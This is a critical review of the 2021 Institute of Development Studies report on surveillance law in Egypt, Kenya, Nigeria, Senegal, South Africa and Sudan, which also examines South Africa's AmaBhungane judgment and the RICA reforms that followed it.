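# "Surveillance Law in Africa: A Review of Six Countries" (Tony Roberts and colleagues, 2021)

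## What the report is and how it measures a surveillance law

*Surveillance Law in Africa*, by Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues, compares the laws under which Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan may monitor people's communications. The Institute of Development Studies, a research charity in Brighton, England, published the 203-page report in October 2021. Tony Roberts, a research fellow there who works on digital rights, edited it. Three of the other authors wrote two country chapters each: Mohamed Farahat on Egypt and Sudan, Grace Mutung'u on Kenya and South Africa, and Ridwan Oloyede on Nigeria and Senegal. The fifth author is Abrar Mohamed Ali, a digital rights researcher in Khartoum. Before the chapters, a synthesis of about 40 pages compares the six countries.

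Communications surveillance means monitoring, intercepting, collecting or keeping people's communications or the data about them. These data, called metadata, include who contacted whom, when and from where. Targeted surveillance is directed at a named person or place, on stated grounds. In mass, or bulk, surveillance, a state collects many people's communications without suspecting any of them individually. Intercepting calls once took several people for each target. Software can now search internet and mobile traffic for keywords, which makes mass surveillance affordable.

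Tony Roberts and colleagues wrote *Surveillance Law in Africa: A Review of Six Countries* as members of the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists, analysts and researchers from seven African countries. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar, funded the project with $40,000 over seven months, according to the Institute of Development Studies' project page, *Surveillance Law in Africa*. In February of the same year, the network had published a broader study, *Digital Rights in Closing Civic Space* (Roberts, 2021), which collected reports on ten countries and listed digital surveillance among the five tactics that governments used most to shut down political life online. The surveillance law review covers five of those countries and adds Senegal.

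### The question and the method

All six countries' constitutions guarantee private communication. Egypt's calls it "inviolable", and Nigeria's explicitly protects correspondence and telephone conversations. But ordinary statutes make exceptions for terrorism, crime, national security and, in some countries, public morality. Roberts and colleagues wanted to know which legal provisions protect privacy and keep surveillance narrowly targeted despite these exceptions.

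"Surveillance Law in Africa" describes all surveillance as a violation of privacy, and some violations as lawful. Under international human rights law, an interference with privacy is usually not a violation if a clear law permits it and a real need justifies it. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the report quotes, forbids "arbitrary interference" with privacy. The difference in wording matters little for comparing the six countries, because on either view, whether surveillance is permissible depends on the conditions the law sets.

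The research ran from April to August 2021. Because of the pandemic and a tight budget, the researchers did no fieldwork and worked from statutes and published sources. This did little to limit their analysis of the laws' text, but they had to rely on journalists, campaign groups and earlier scholars to learn how police and intelligence agencies use the laws.

Each chapter author had to answer the same twelve questions. The first questions cover the government's reasons for surveillance, the international conventions it has joined, the domestic laws that enable or limit surveillance, and how those laws compare with other countries' laws and with a UN draft instrument. The next ones cover definitions of key terms, how safeguards work in practice, how effective the law is, and whether surveillance is "legal, necessary and proportionate". The last three cover court cases, gaps and recommendations.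 The design is most useful for comparing countries on the same question, such as court cases in Kenya and Senegal.

Roberts and colleagues chose six countries that span four regions and three language groups and include the funder's focal countries. They acknowledge that the final list also depended on which legal experts they could find and pay in time. The list includes no central African or Portuguese-speaking state. The six are case studies, so their results shouldn't be treated as an average for the continent's 54 states.

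### The comparison that the authors dropped

The original plan called for chapter authors to compare each country's law with the law of the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe. The Institute of Development Studies' project page still lists the law of OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, as a point of comparison.

Roberts and colleagues gave this up because they thought the models were poor. The United States rushed through the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the American Civil Liberties Union says most of the convictions from its surveillance powers had nothing to do with terrorism. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed American and British agencies carrying out mass surveillance far beyond their legal powers. Both countries then reformed their laws, but civil liberties groups cited in the report say the USA Freedom Act and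 Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 legalised much of what they should have stopped. The team also resisted the idea that African law must always be judged against American and European law. It preferred documents that use the same human rights language as the six countries' constitutions.

The report's objection to Western models is fair, but because every real law falls short of the ideal it uses instead, a reader cannot tell whether Kenya's falls further short than Britain's. The case against the Western models is also brief and relies on campaigning organisations. The report treats Germany leniently, as a country whose main surveillance act makes mass surveillance illegal, although Mutung'u's South Africa chapter mentions a 2020 German judgment on foreign interception and a 2021 revision of the law.

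The chapters still included a question about other countries' laws, and each author handled it differently. Farahat answered it for Egypt mainly with international standards. Oloyede compared Nigeria and Senegal mostly with South Africa. Mutung'u looked at American law and found that investigators in criminal cases must tell people, within 90 days of the end of the court order, that they have been under surveillance. South Africa's main interception law had no such rule. A few more findings like this would have shown which demands some state already meets.

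### Three standards and their legal force

Roberts and colleagues used three international documents instead of foreign law. The oldest is the International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance. More than 40 privacy and security experts drafted the principles at a meeting in Brussels in October 2012, and they were launched at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva in September 2013. Privacy International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other campaign groups coordinated the drafting, and over 600 organisations signed. The principles are not legally binding, so their authority depends on how well they restate the human rights law that binds states.

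The UN Draft Legal Instrument on Government-led Surveillance and Privacy (2018) is a detailed guide to writing a surveillance law. The drafting group included people from technology companies, civil society groups, police and intelligence agencies, and universities. It worked under the auspices of the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, an independent expert. The instrument was still a draft when the report came out, and the "UN" in its title does not mean that member states had agreed to it.

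African states have more reason to heed the Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which supervises the African Charter, adopted it in 2019 to update a declaration of 2002. Its Principle 41 deals with communications surveillance. States may not collect communications indiscriminately. They may carry out targeted surveillance only under a law and on reasonable suspicion, and the law must provide for:

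- prior authorisation by an independent and impartial judicial authority
- due process
- limits on time, manner, place and scope
- notification after the surveillance ends
- openness about the nature and scope of its use
- regular review by an independent body

The Charter is a treaty that gives the Commission the task of laying down principles on which African legislatures can build, and the Commission wrote the Declaration as part of that task. States do not ratify the Declaration, but a court can use it to interpret binding law. Its basis in the Charter is also less direct than it looks, because the Charter has no specific right to privacy, as Mutung'u points out in the Kenya chapter. The binding rule is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence. Roberts and colleagues blur the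 difference between the binding Covenant and the non-binding Declaration when they list both among the conventions that all six countries have adopted.

Roberts and colleagues also emphasize the agreement among the three documents, which they call a "relatively settled consensus". The documents do agree, but partly because, by the researchers' own account, many elements of Principle 41 come from the two earlier texts. Principle 41 is looser on one point than the researchers' later list of criteria. It allows targeted surveillance on suspicion of a serious crime "or for any other legitimate aim", and leaves those aims undefined.

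### The nine principles

Roberts and colleagues derived nine requirements for a surveillance law from the three documents. The requirements are easiest to follow in the order they would apply to a request for surveillance.

An agency that wants to intercept someone's calls must first get approval from a *competent judicial authority*, a judge who understands digital technology and human rights and has the resources to handle the volume of applications. *Legality* means the statute names the agencies that may apply and the surveillance they may carry out. The statute should also make all other surveillance a crime, set the penalties, and keep the resulting evidence out of court. The application must serve a *legitimate aim*, one of a limited number of purposes that the statute defines precisely enough for any judge to read them the same way. Preventing terrorism could be such an aim, as could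 preventing serious crime, for which Roberts and colleagues suggest a threshold of ten years in prison. An unexplained reference to "national security" is too vague.

The judge then considers the particular case. There are *reasonable grounds* for surveillance if the person very probably poses an imminent threat to a legitimate aim and the surveillance will very probably produce the evidence needed to remove that threat. Under *necessity*, the judge refuses if a less intrusive method would obtain the same evidence. Under *proportionality*, the scope and length of the surveillance must match the seriousness of the threat, and the application should name the person or premises. Tapping one suspect's phone for a month might be proportionate, but copying the communications traffic of the suspect's whole neighbourhood would not be.

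The remaining requirements apply after the judge has decided. *Notification* means telling people, at the earliest appropriate time, that they have been under surveillance, so that they can challenge it. *Transparency* requires annual public reports with the number of requests, the grounds and the authorisations. *Independent oversight* requires a body separate from the investigating agencies, the judiciary and the executive, with enough staff and access to every application and authorisation.

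### How far the ratings can be trusted

A one-page table summarises the comparison, with a row for each principle and a column for each country. The colour of each of the 54 cells shows whether the country's legislation provides for that principle fully, partially or not at all. Roberts and colleagues explain what each colour means but give no rule for choosing between them.

That is a serious gap, because most of the nine principles combine several demands. A statute may name the agencies that can intercept calls but set no penalty for anyone else who does. Kenyan law requires applicants to show necessity but does not define how a judge should test it. Both could count as partial provision, though a generous reader could count the Kenyan law as full provision. Without a rule, another team could colour the same laws differently, and there would be no way to tell which team was right.

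Somebody also had to work out the ratings from the chapters, because the twelve questions do not cover the nine principles one at a time. Notification has no question of its own, and legality, necessity and proportionality share one. Roberts and colleagues do not explain who chose the colour for each cell or whether a second person checked. Nine outside readers commented on the report, but four of them had written chapters in the network's earlier volume.

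Three authors covered two countries each, so some of the difference between Nigeria and Kenya may come from how Oloyede and Mutung'u assessed them. The volume also contradicts itself about oversight in South Africa. Oloyede credits the country with an "independent oversight board" of the kind that the International Principles describe, but according to the South Africa summary in the synthesis, no oversight body there is independent of both the authorising judge and the state agencies.

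The table is also supposed to cover protections in legislation, yet three of its six columns have footnotes because the protections do not fully apply. Egypt's emergency law removes them, Sudan's national security law lets agencies override them, and South Africa's Constitutional Court has suspended parts of the law to add new ones. The written summaries mix law and practice too. Nigeria's entry under necessity, for example, includes both the legal requirement and the observation that police search journalists' phones without warrants. The table works best as an index to the chapters, and it is not precise enough to rank the six countries by adding up their colours.

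### What the nine principles leave out

The International Principles number thirteen. Eight of the nine have a counterpart there under much the same name. Reasonable grounds is the exception: the thirteen treat it as part of proportionality, while Principle 41 of the African Declaration speaks of "specific and reasonable suspicion". That leaves five of the thirteen without a row in the table:

- adequacy, meaning that surveillance must be capable of achieving its aim
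- due process
- the integrity of communications and systems
- safeguards for international cooperation
- safeguards against illegitimate access, with a right to an effective remedy

Roberts and colleagues include some of this content under other headings. They justify notification by due process, put penalties for unlawful surveillance under legality, and cover much of adequacy under reasonable grounds.

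No row in the table covers the integrity of communications and systems. Under this principle, a state should not force companies to build interception into their networks, or weaken everyone's security to reach a few suspects. A country could therefore satisfy all nine principles in the table and still require every phone company to keep a way in for the police. The subject does come up repeatedly in the chapters, especially in connection with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. Oloyede cites the principle against Nigeria's rule that operators must make their networks interceptable, and criticises Senegal's limits on strong encryption. Farahat objects to Egypt's ban on encryption equipment without official permission.

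The country summaries that go through the nine principles also omit data retention, a legal duty on phone and internet companies to store users' data for a set period. The International Principles reject this duty under the heading of integrity, and several chapters criticise it.

The list also fits some kinds of surveillance better than others. Roberts and colleagues define state surveillance broadly enough to include tracking people's movements, and the chapters cover SIM card registration, biometric identity systems and street cameras. But most of the nine principles fit a process in which an agency asks a judge for permission to watch a particular person, whereas street cameras record everyone who passes without a separate request for each person. The table therefore doesn't cover much of the expansion in surveillance that worries Roberts and colleagues.

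### The claim to be first

Roberts and colleagues present their review as the first comparative analysis of African legal surveillance frameworks, but they don't describe a literature search that would support this. They cite the introduction to the ten-country volume that Roberts edited as evidence that research on surveillance technologies and practices in Africa is scarce. That volume is also presented as a first, on online civic space.

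"Surveillance Law in Africa" cites several earlier works on similar subjects. Global Information Society Watch, a series from the Association for Progressive Communications and the Dutch foundation Hivos, devoted its 2014 edition to communications surveillance. The chapter authors cite it on Egypt, Kenya and Senegal, and its Egyptian contributor had already assessed the emergency law against the International Principles. CIPESA, a technology policy organisation in Kampala, published a study of digital rights across Africa in 2019, which Mutung'u cites for the point that many governments carry out surveillance with no stated legal basis and no oversight. Paradigm Initiative, in Lagos, also covered state surveillance in a regional report that year. In 2021 Article 19 Eastern Africa and two partner organisations examined surveillance and data protection in Kenya and Uganda during the pandemic.

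Unlike the six-country review, the 2014 collection consists of separate national essays, the regional reports deal with digital rights in general, and the pandemic study covers two countries in an emergency. Roberts and colleagues may well have been the first to assess the surveillance laws of several African countries using the same questions and criteria. The broader suggestion that comparison of African surveillance law began with them gives too little credit to the African organisations whose work they cite.

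## Checks after surveillance is authorised, and the role of the courts

After a judge approves an interception, notification, public reporting and independent oversight can help establish whether the approval was justified. Published figures can show whether judges ever refuse a request, but not whether an application was truthful. Checking that requires telling the person concerned about the interception or letting an independent body inspect the files.

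*AmaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism NPC and Another v Minister of Justice* (2021), a judgment of the Constitutional Court of South Africa, shows why one check cannot replace another. The police wanted to tap the phones of two journalists, Mzilikazi wa Afrika and Stephen Hofstatter, who were investigating police corruption. Officers told the judge that the numbers belonged to people suspected of bombing cash machines, and the judge approved the taps. In an annual report, this would have appeared as one more approval in a serious criminal case. The journalists would have spotted the lie at once if they had been told about the taps, but the police did not have to tell them.

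The right to go to court is also of little use to people who don't know they are under surveillance. Egypt's Cybercrime Law of 2018 lets people challenge a surveillance order in court, according to Farahat's Egypt chapter, but no Egyptian law gives them a right to learn that the order exists.

### What the six countries had in 2021

Roberts and colleagues found almost nothing under these three headings outside South Africa.

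| Country | Notification | Public reporting | Independent oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | None | None | None |
| Kenya | None | None | None specific to surveillance; a board hears complaints about the intelligence service |
| Nigeria | None | None; unpublished annual reports go to the attorney general | None |
| Senegal | None | None | None |
| South Africa | None in the statute; a court-ordered rule from February 2021 | The authorising judge reports to a parliamentary committee | An inspector-general and a parliamentary committee |
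| Sudan | None | None | None |

Nigeria's reports at least mean that somebody collects the information. But they go to the attorney general, who belongs to the same government as the agencies that carry out the surveillance, and neither legislators nor the public see them. Publishing the reports with sensitive details removed would cost the government little. Kenya's complaints board depends on people coming forward, but people cannot complain about surveillance they do not know about.

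The Senegalese state did not supply information on its surveillance requests, but the phone company Orange did. Orange's transparency report ranked Senegal second for the number of surveillance requests among all the countries where the company operates. This suggests heavy use of surveillance, but the ranking does not show how many of the requests a judge had approved, or for what crimes.

The volume's disagreement over whether South Africa has an independent oversight board is easier to settle. The synthesis found no such board, and the Constitutional Court's account of the main interception law, the Regulation of Interception of Communications and Provision of Communication-Related Information Act of 2002 (RICA), supports that finding. Under RICA, the heads of the interception centres report to the director of the office that runs them. The court mentions no independent board. It quotes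 the UN Human Rights Committee's 2015 concern about RICA's "relatively weak safeguards, oversight and remedies", and it found that the secrecy of the judge's work pointed to a lack of accountability.

South Africa has an Inspector-General of Intelligence, who works under a separate law and has a mixed record. In 2006, after a minister asked it to investigate, the office concluded that an intelligence team had fabricated emails in an operation against the businessman Sakumzi Macozoma. Three years later, a journalist asked the office about his own phone, without success.

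### The journalist who could not find out

The journalist was Stephen Sole, managing partner of amaBhungane, an investigative journalism centre. He began to suspect in 2008 that someone was intercepting his calls. When he asked the Inspector-General in 2009, the office replied that it had found no wrongdoing by the intelligence agency or the police, and that RICA prohibited it from giving him any details.

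He learned the truth by accident in 2015, when transcripts of his phone conversations with a state prosecutor appeared in the papers of a court case to which he was not a party. He asked again, and in 2016 the State Security Agency gave him the transcripts and two extensions of the original surveillance order. It said that it had no other records and did not give him the order itself, which would have stated the reasons for the surveillance. The Constitutional Court later called the missing document "quite curious".

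Sole and amaBhungane challenged RICA itself and won in the High Court in Pretoria. On 4 February 2021 the Constitutional Court confirmed that RICA violated the right to privacy, because it lacked adequate safeguards in five respects:

- The minister of justice alone chose the retired judge who approves interceptions, known as the designated judge, and could renew the judge's term indefinitely.
- Nobody had to tell people about the surveillance, even after it had ended, and RICA made disclosure a crime.
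- The judge heard only the agency's side, and nothing in the law made up for this.
- The law did not adequately regulate how officials store, copy, share and destroy intercepted data.
- Lawyers and journalists had no extra protection for their clients' and sources' confidences.

Eight of the ten judges supported the main judgment. The other two agreed with much of it, but thought that RICA did not empower the minister to choose the judge. Although RICA never expressly grants this power, the majority held that it was implied, since most interceptions under the law would otherwise be impossible.

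The defect that the government contested most directly was the lack of notification after surveillance. The minister of police argued that the Constitution gives nobody a right to be notified. The majority replied that this was the wrong question. It accepted that telling suspects beforehand would defeat the purpose of surveillance, but found that the government had given no good reason for keeping it secret forever. The court also thought notification would deter officers from misleading the judge, because they would expect a challenge. It pointed to Canada, Denmark, Germany and the United States, which all require some notice after surveillance, with exceptions.

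The court then wrote a temporary rule into RICA that required the agency to notify the person in writing within 90 days of the end of a surveillance order. The agency then had 15 days to certify to the judge that it had done so. A judge could postpone the notice if it would jeopardise the purpose of the surveillance, for up to 90 days at a time and two years in total. The two-year limit made the rule stricter than the High Court's version, under which a panel of judges could have kept postponing the notice year after year. A second temporary rule required agencies to tell the judge when a target was a lawyer or journalist. The judge could then approve the surveillance only if it was necessary despite the person's profession.

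The notification rule helps people most when they can afford a lawyer, and the judges knew that most South Africans cannot. They suggested that the designated judge could automatically review every interception afterwards, mainly on paper, but left the decision to Parliament.

Another weakness is that RICA, on the court's reading, requires officials to keep only "particulars" of applications, orders and results, not the documents themselves. Someone who receives a notice might therefore, like Sole in 2016, know about the surveillance but be unable to find out the reason for it. The court found this record-keeping unconstitutional but did not write a temporary rule to fix it.

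### Bulk interception, and what Roberts and colleagues got wrong

The case also covered a practice outside RICA. The National Communications Centre, a state body, was tapping signals that crossed South Africa's borders, in some cases from undersea cables, and searching them for keywords. The court understood this to include all internet traffic entering or leaving the country. The minister of state security argued that the National Strategic Intelligence Act permitted the practice because it requires the intelligence services to "gather, correlate, evaluate and analyse" intelligence.

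The court found this wording ambiguous at best and chose the reading that better protected privacy. The Act does not set out how, when or for how long the services may collect communications, and RICA forbids interception without an order. No law authorised the practice, so it was unlawful.

The court declared RICA invalid but suspended the declaration for 36 months, because it thought striking the law down immediately would seriously disrupt the country's surveillance system. RICA stayed in force with the two temporary rules added, and interceptions already carried out under it remained lawful. Only the ruling on bulk interception took effect at once. Roberts and colleagues instead say that the court suspended the state's surveillance powers and found bulk interception unnecessary and disproportionate.

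The court ruled against bulk interception only because no law authorised it, so Parliament could try to pass one. If the court had found the practice disproportionate, Parliament would have had to narrow it. Werksmans, a South African law firm, describes a bill with rules for bulk interception. Under the bill, officials conducting it would have to follow RICA's procedure if they needed to put a South African citizen under surveillance. The firm warns that the bill's notification process would be easy to get around. Any such law could still face a new constitutional challenge, whose outcome the 2021 judgment did not decide.

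Roberts and colleagues also say the court found that the designated judge lacked the resources to handle a very high volume of applications, and that the reports to Parliament contained too little detail. The majority made neither finding, though both criticisms may be fair. It did write that it did not know how many surveillance orders officials carried out over any period, and gave this as a reason not to impose automatic review straight away. The highest court's lack of this basic figure is better evidence for public reporting than the finding about reports to Parliament that Roberts and colleagues attribute to it.

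### What happened to RICA next

Parliament had until 3 February 2024 to correct the law. It passed an amendment bill on 6 December 2023, but President Cyril Ramaphosa had not signed it by the deadline, when the temporary rules on notification, lawyers and journalists lapsed.

The president had not realised this would happen, according to the Constitutional Court's later judgment, *President of the Republic of South Africa v Speaker* (2025). His advisers had told him that the temporary rules would last until the new law was in place. They learned otherwise from a letter of 30 August 2024, in which the head of the justice department warned that anything the designated judge did might now be unlawful. The judge's term ended on 10 September, and nobody replaced her because the court had declared the method of appointment unconstitutional and no new method existed.

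The main system stopped because there was no designated judge to decide requests for interception orders, which piled up. RICA also lets ordinary judges and magistrates authorise access to communications data more than 90 days old. Roberts and colleagues' claim that South Africa's surveillance powers had been suspended was wrong when they published it in 2021, but a missed deadline and an expired term had made it close to the truth by late 2024.

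In November 2024 Ramaphosa sent the bill back to Parliament because he had concluded that it did not properly fix the defects, above all on notification. He then asked the court for help, and on 25 July 2025 it unanimously put a new arrangement in place. Three retired judges now share the work of the designated judge, and each decides applications alone. The Chief Justice nominates them, and the minister must appoint them for a single term of 24 months. The court also restored the temporary rules on notification, lawyers and journalists, this time with no expiry date, so they apply until Parliament fixes the defects.

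The president had also asked the Constitutional Court of South Africa to require three judges to decide each application together and to add a new section on how officials handle intercepted data. The court refused both requests because the new appointments were enough to get the system working again. This left two of the five defects from 2021, the one-sided hearing and the handling of data, without a remedy. Parliament had not yet responded to the president's objections.

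### How well strategic litigation has worked

Strategic litigation means going to court to change a law or practice as well as to settle one dispute. Roberts and colleagues think it can improve surveillance law, citing South Africa and Kenya, where they say it has raised public awareness and brought reform. In the other four countries, they write, nobody had yet challenged surveillance law or practice. The accounts in their chapters are less consistent than this summary.

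The Kenyan government widened its surveillance powers through a security law passed in December 2014, after a series of terrorist attacks. The opposition coalition CORD challenged the law, but in 2015 the court upheld the interception powers. A year later, campaigners won an important privacy case against a government list of people with HIV, but the ruling did not change the law on intercepting calls.

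Kenya's communications regulator wanted to connect a phone-monitoring system to the mobile networks, and said its purpose was to find counterfeit phones. The mobile operator Safaricom and others objected that less invasive methods would do. The High Court declared the system unconstitutional in 2018, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed the project to resume, on condition that the regulator consulted the public on its guidelines. The synthesis appears to refer to this case when it praises phone companies' ability to resist government demands in court, but it leaves out the appeal, which Mutung'u's chapter includes.

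A 2020 judgment on Kenya's digital identity system, *huduma namba*, was more cautious. The system combines identity records from different agencies and links them to fingerprints and other biometric data. The court said that the government needed to enact a comprehensive regulatory framework for the system.

Oloyede's chapter on Nigeria directly contradicts the synthesis. It records that campaigners had already challenged the country's data retention rules and lost twice. By leaving out this case, the synthesis makes litigation look untried in Nigeria.

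In Egypt, a citizen went to court to stop the interior ministry from buying software to monitor social media. The administrative court dismissed the case on procedural grounds in February 2017 and noted that the contract was already in force. Farahat is somewhat encouraged that the ministry did not deny using surveillance. He also cites a Constitutional Court ruling against an article of the emergency law that let the authorities search and arrest people without following normal criminal procedure. But that court did not rule on the president's power under the same law to order surveillance of all messages. Farahat concludes that litigation has "great potential" in Egypt, but the evidence supports only the much weaker claim that Egyptian judges have occasionally limited emergency powers.

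Judges in these cases seem more willing to stop a particular scheme or demand safeguards than to remove a power that a statute clearly grants. In AmaBhungane, for example, Sole did not ask the court to end interception, and the judges accepted that the state needs it to fight serious crime. There are too few cases to be sure, but a lawyer choosing what to challenge in Nigeria or Senegal would have reason to start with missing safeguards.

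South Africa also makes such cases less risky to bring. Under the general rule in constitutional cases, the state pays the legal costs of a private party that defeats it, while a private party that loses pays only its own. The Constitutional Court applied this rule to amaBhungane and overturned the High Court's decision to award no costs. Roberts and colleagues credit the country's success to its strong civil society, independent courts and free media. These surely helped, but a campaign group in a country without a similar rule could face a large bill if it lost.

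Roberts and colleagues found no documented case against state surveillance in Senegal, and suggest that secrecy and a lack of public reporting may partly explain this. Sole's experience makes that explanation plausible. He could prove that the state had intercepted his calls only because transcripts surfaced in someone else's case, seven years after he first suspected it.

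## Surveillance outside the law, and what the report recommends

Legal safeguards protect people only when officials follow them. Roberts and colleagues concluded that officials in all six countries also spied on people in ways the law did not allow, and they list this among six factors that erode privacy:

- new laws that widen the state's surveillance powers
- vague laws with too few safeguards
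- a growing supply of surveillance technology
- surveillance beyond what the law permits
- impunity for the officials responsible
- civil society groups that lack the capacity to hold the state to account

Egypt's Cybercrime Law of 2018 illustrates the first two factors. It requires phone and internet companies to store users' data for 180 days, and its definition of national security includes "anything related to the affairs of the Presidency". The third factor includes automated searching, which now uses artificial intelligence and makes mass surveillance affordable.

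The factors don't fit every country equally well, although the Institute of Development Studies' launch press release, *State surveillance of citizens going unchecked across Africa* (2021), applies all six to each country. Weak civil society explains much more in Egypt and Sudan than in South Africa, where amaBhungane's victory shows that civil society can hold the state to account in court.

### Evidence from the six countries

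The evidence is strongest for South Africa, where the Constitutional Court ruled bulk interception unlawful. Mutung'u's chapter adds a criminal case, *State v Agliotti*, in which the court refused to admit mobile phone records. Investigators had extended their orders to the accused man's lawyer, private investigator and family. Mutung'u also cites the researcher Jane Duncan, who compared the number of orders that judges issued with the number of interceptions that the state's interception office reported. The mismatch suggested to Duncan that agencies often use one order for several interceptions. Between 2008 and 2015, there were at least 315 applications a year, with a peak of 752 in 2015, and judges refused very few.

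In Egypt, police have stopped young people in public places and searched their phones for signs of anti-government activity, according to a United States government report on human rights in 2020. Farahat considers these searches breaches of the Cybercrime Law, because the police did not first get permission from the investigating authority.

The gravest allegation concerns Kenya. The London campaign group Privacy International reported in 2017 that law enforcement officers were using phone companies' data to follow people, and linked this surveillance to extrajudicial killings. Mutung'u relies on that one report and cites no court finding that confirms it.

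Nigerian police arrested the journalist Samuel Ogundipe in 2018 using data from a phone company. They also used call records to find a student who had opened a parody Twitter account in the name of former president Goodluck Jonathan, and held the student for 54 days. Oloyede presents these cases as examples of disregard for legal safeguards, but does not establish whether the police had court orders. Under 2011 regulations, a senior officer can get a subscriber's registration details from the communications regulator by written request, without a judge's approval. The police may therefore have obtained some of the data lawfully, in which case the regulations are at fault. Oloyede acknowledges a similar gap in the evidence on state governors who bought equipment to spy on opponents, writing that this "presumably" happened outside the law.

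Sudan's former ruler Omar al-Bashir had a unit called the Cyber-Jihadists, which spied on activists, journalists and opposition parties. His government also used spyware from the company Hacking Team. Sudan's National Security Law lets security officers seize communications data without a judge's approval, so some of this surveillance may have been legal in Sudan while violating international human rights law.

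The evidence is thinnest for Senegal. Oloyede cites a United States government report that the security services there commonly tapped phones illegally in 2010, and a report by the non-profit association OSIRIS that someone had monitored citizens' phone lines. Oloyede does not name a victim or an agency in describing either report.

The volume gives two versions of a statistic on Senegal from the phone company Orange. According to Oloyede's chapter, the Senegalese government made the second-highest number of requests for customer data in Africa in 2016. The synthesis cites the chapter but ranks Senegal second among all the countries that Orange serves. The chapter's version seems safer, because Orange has large markets in France, Spain and Poland, and it would be surprising if a country of about 15 million people had made more requests than all but one of Orange's markets worldwide. Neither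 version gives the number of requests.

### What the finding of impunity rests on

Roberts and colleagues recorded no case in any of the six countries of a state employee being prosecuted or disciplined for illegitimate surveillance. In *Surveillance laws are failing to protect privacy rights*, an article for The Conversation Africa, Roberts (2021) wrote that the team had found no examples of officials "being charged, subject to legal sanctions, resigning or being fired".

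The lack of known punishments is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers worked from published sources and intelligence agencies rarely publish their disciplinary decisions. None of the twelve questions that guided the chapters asked specifically about prosecutions or discipline, and the researchers do not describe a search of court records. They can reasonably say that they came across no punishment, but in the executive summary they treat "the absence of any prosecutions" as proof of impunity. A single prosecution in any of the six countries would disprove the claim that there were none, and South Africa, with its active press and independent courts, would be the first place to look for one.

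The finding also depends on what counts as an offence. The authors use "illegal" and "illegitimate" almost interchangeably, but prosecutors can only charge officials with breaking domestic law. When Egypt's president orders surveillance of all messages under the emergency law, the order may breach all nine principles without being a crime in Egypt. The lack of prosecutions there may reflect how much the law permits more than prosecutors' reluctance to enforce it.

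In Kenya and Nigeria the problem is different, because unlawful interception is already a crime. Kenya's anti-terrorism law makes it an offence for a police officer to intercept communications without authorisation, and its cybercrime law allows a fine of about $200,000 for unauthorised interception. Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act sets a prison term of up to two years. If officials there go unpunished, new penalties alone will change little, because someone still has to discover the offence and prosecutors have to be willing to charge state agents.

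Impunity also occurs outside Africa. In Computer Weekly's *Illegal state surveillance in Africa ‘carried out with impunity’*, Roberts pointed out that American courts had ruled the National Security Agency's conduct illegal after the Snowden leaks, but that he knew of nobody who had faced consequences.

### Spending and suppliers

Nigeria spent about 46 billion naira ($127.6 million) on surveillance-related activities and equipment in 2017, according to Oloyede, and budgeted almost 9 billion naira ($22.8 million) for 2020. In July 2021 its Senate approved another 4.8 billion naira ($11 million) for the National Intelligence Agency to buy systems for intercepting WhatsApp messages and calls on the Thuraya satellite network, though the approval doesn't show that the equipment can read encrypted messages.

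Roberts told Computer Weekly that Nigeria's surveillance budget exceeded $100 million a year. The Nigeria chapter gives two annual figures. Only the 2017 figure is that high, and the 2020 figure is less than a fifth of it. Roberts and colleagues also rank Nigeria as the biggest spender of the six countries. The ranking may well be right, but the chapters on Egypt, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa contain no comparable totals. Nigeria may rank first because its budget documents and investigative press made its spending easier to find.

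The equipment comes from many countries. Nigeria has bought from Israel, Germany, Britain, the United States and China. In Kenya, the mobile operator Safaricom and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei installed street cameras with facial recognition in Nairobi and Mombasa. Roberts divides the market into three parts: tools for monitoring social media, systems for intercepting phone and internet traffic, and spyware for individual phones. He places IBM, Palantir and Cisco from the United States, and Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua from China, in the second group. The interview does not link these companies to particular contracts, and Roberts acknowledges that "nobody has a comprehensive understanding" of who supplies what.

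He also said that the technologies "don't come from within Africa", but Mutung'u's chapter describes South Africa as a producer of surveillance technology and the birthplace of VASTech, a company that started with government funding and was implicated in supplying surveillance equipment to Libya in 2011.

### What the authors recommend, and to whom

Most of the recommendations to *governments and legislators* concern the text of the law. The report recommends that each country pass a single surveillance law that replaces earlier ones, closely defines the legitimate aims of surveillance, and incorporates the International Principles. It also recommends that each country set penalties for illegal surveillance and enforce them consistently. This last recommendation matters most in Kenya and Nigeria, for the reasons above.

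Roberts and colleagues recommend, in a single sentence, ending the supply of surveillance technology to countries that violate privacy rights. They do not say who should end it. The Institute of Development Studies called for an end to commercial sales to states "proven to be violating privacy rights", but did not say who would decide whether a violation had been proven. Roberts called cutting off supply the shortest route out of "digital authoritarianism". He thought people in the supplier countries should campaign for this, and that much of the technology would move through the same channels as arms.

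The proposed ban has two problems. First, Roberts and colleagues found violations in all six countries, so it would cover South Africa and Kenya as well as Egypt and Sudan. By their account of the Snowden affair, it would once have covered Britain and the United States too. Second, police need some equipment even for the narrow, judge-approved surveillance that the authors accept. A narrower rule would be easier to defend, such as a ban on exporting spyware and bulk interception systems to states that don't require a judge to approve their use. Any such rule would have to bind South African exporters as well.

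*Civil society organisations* should raise public awareness of privacy rights and surveillance practices, and build coalitions with journalists, policymakers, technologists and researchers to press for reform. The country chapters make more concrete recommendations. Oloyede wants Nigerian campaigners to make more freedom of information requests, though he describes mixed results. In 2013 the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative asked the government for details of a $40 million surveillance contract with the Israeli company Elbit Systems. It got no reply, and a court refused to order one. Four years later the group asked a ministry about two planned satellites, and this time the court ordered disclosure.

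The report recommends that *researchers* find out what has worked to restrict illegitimate surveillance, study who drives surveillance in each country, and map which companies supply which technologies to which states. Governments would need this map before they could introduce workable restrictions on sales, because they cannot control exports they don't know about. Roberts and other researchers took up the mapping in a 2023 study of surveillance technology suppliers.

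### Whether a single law would help

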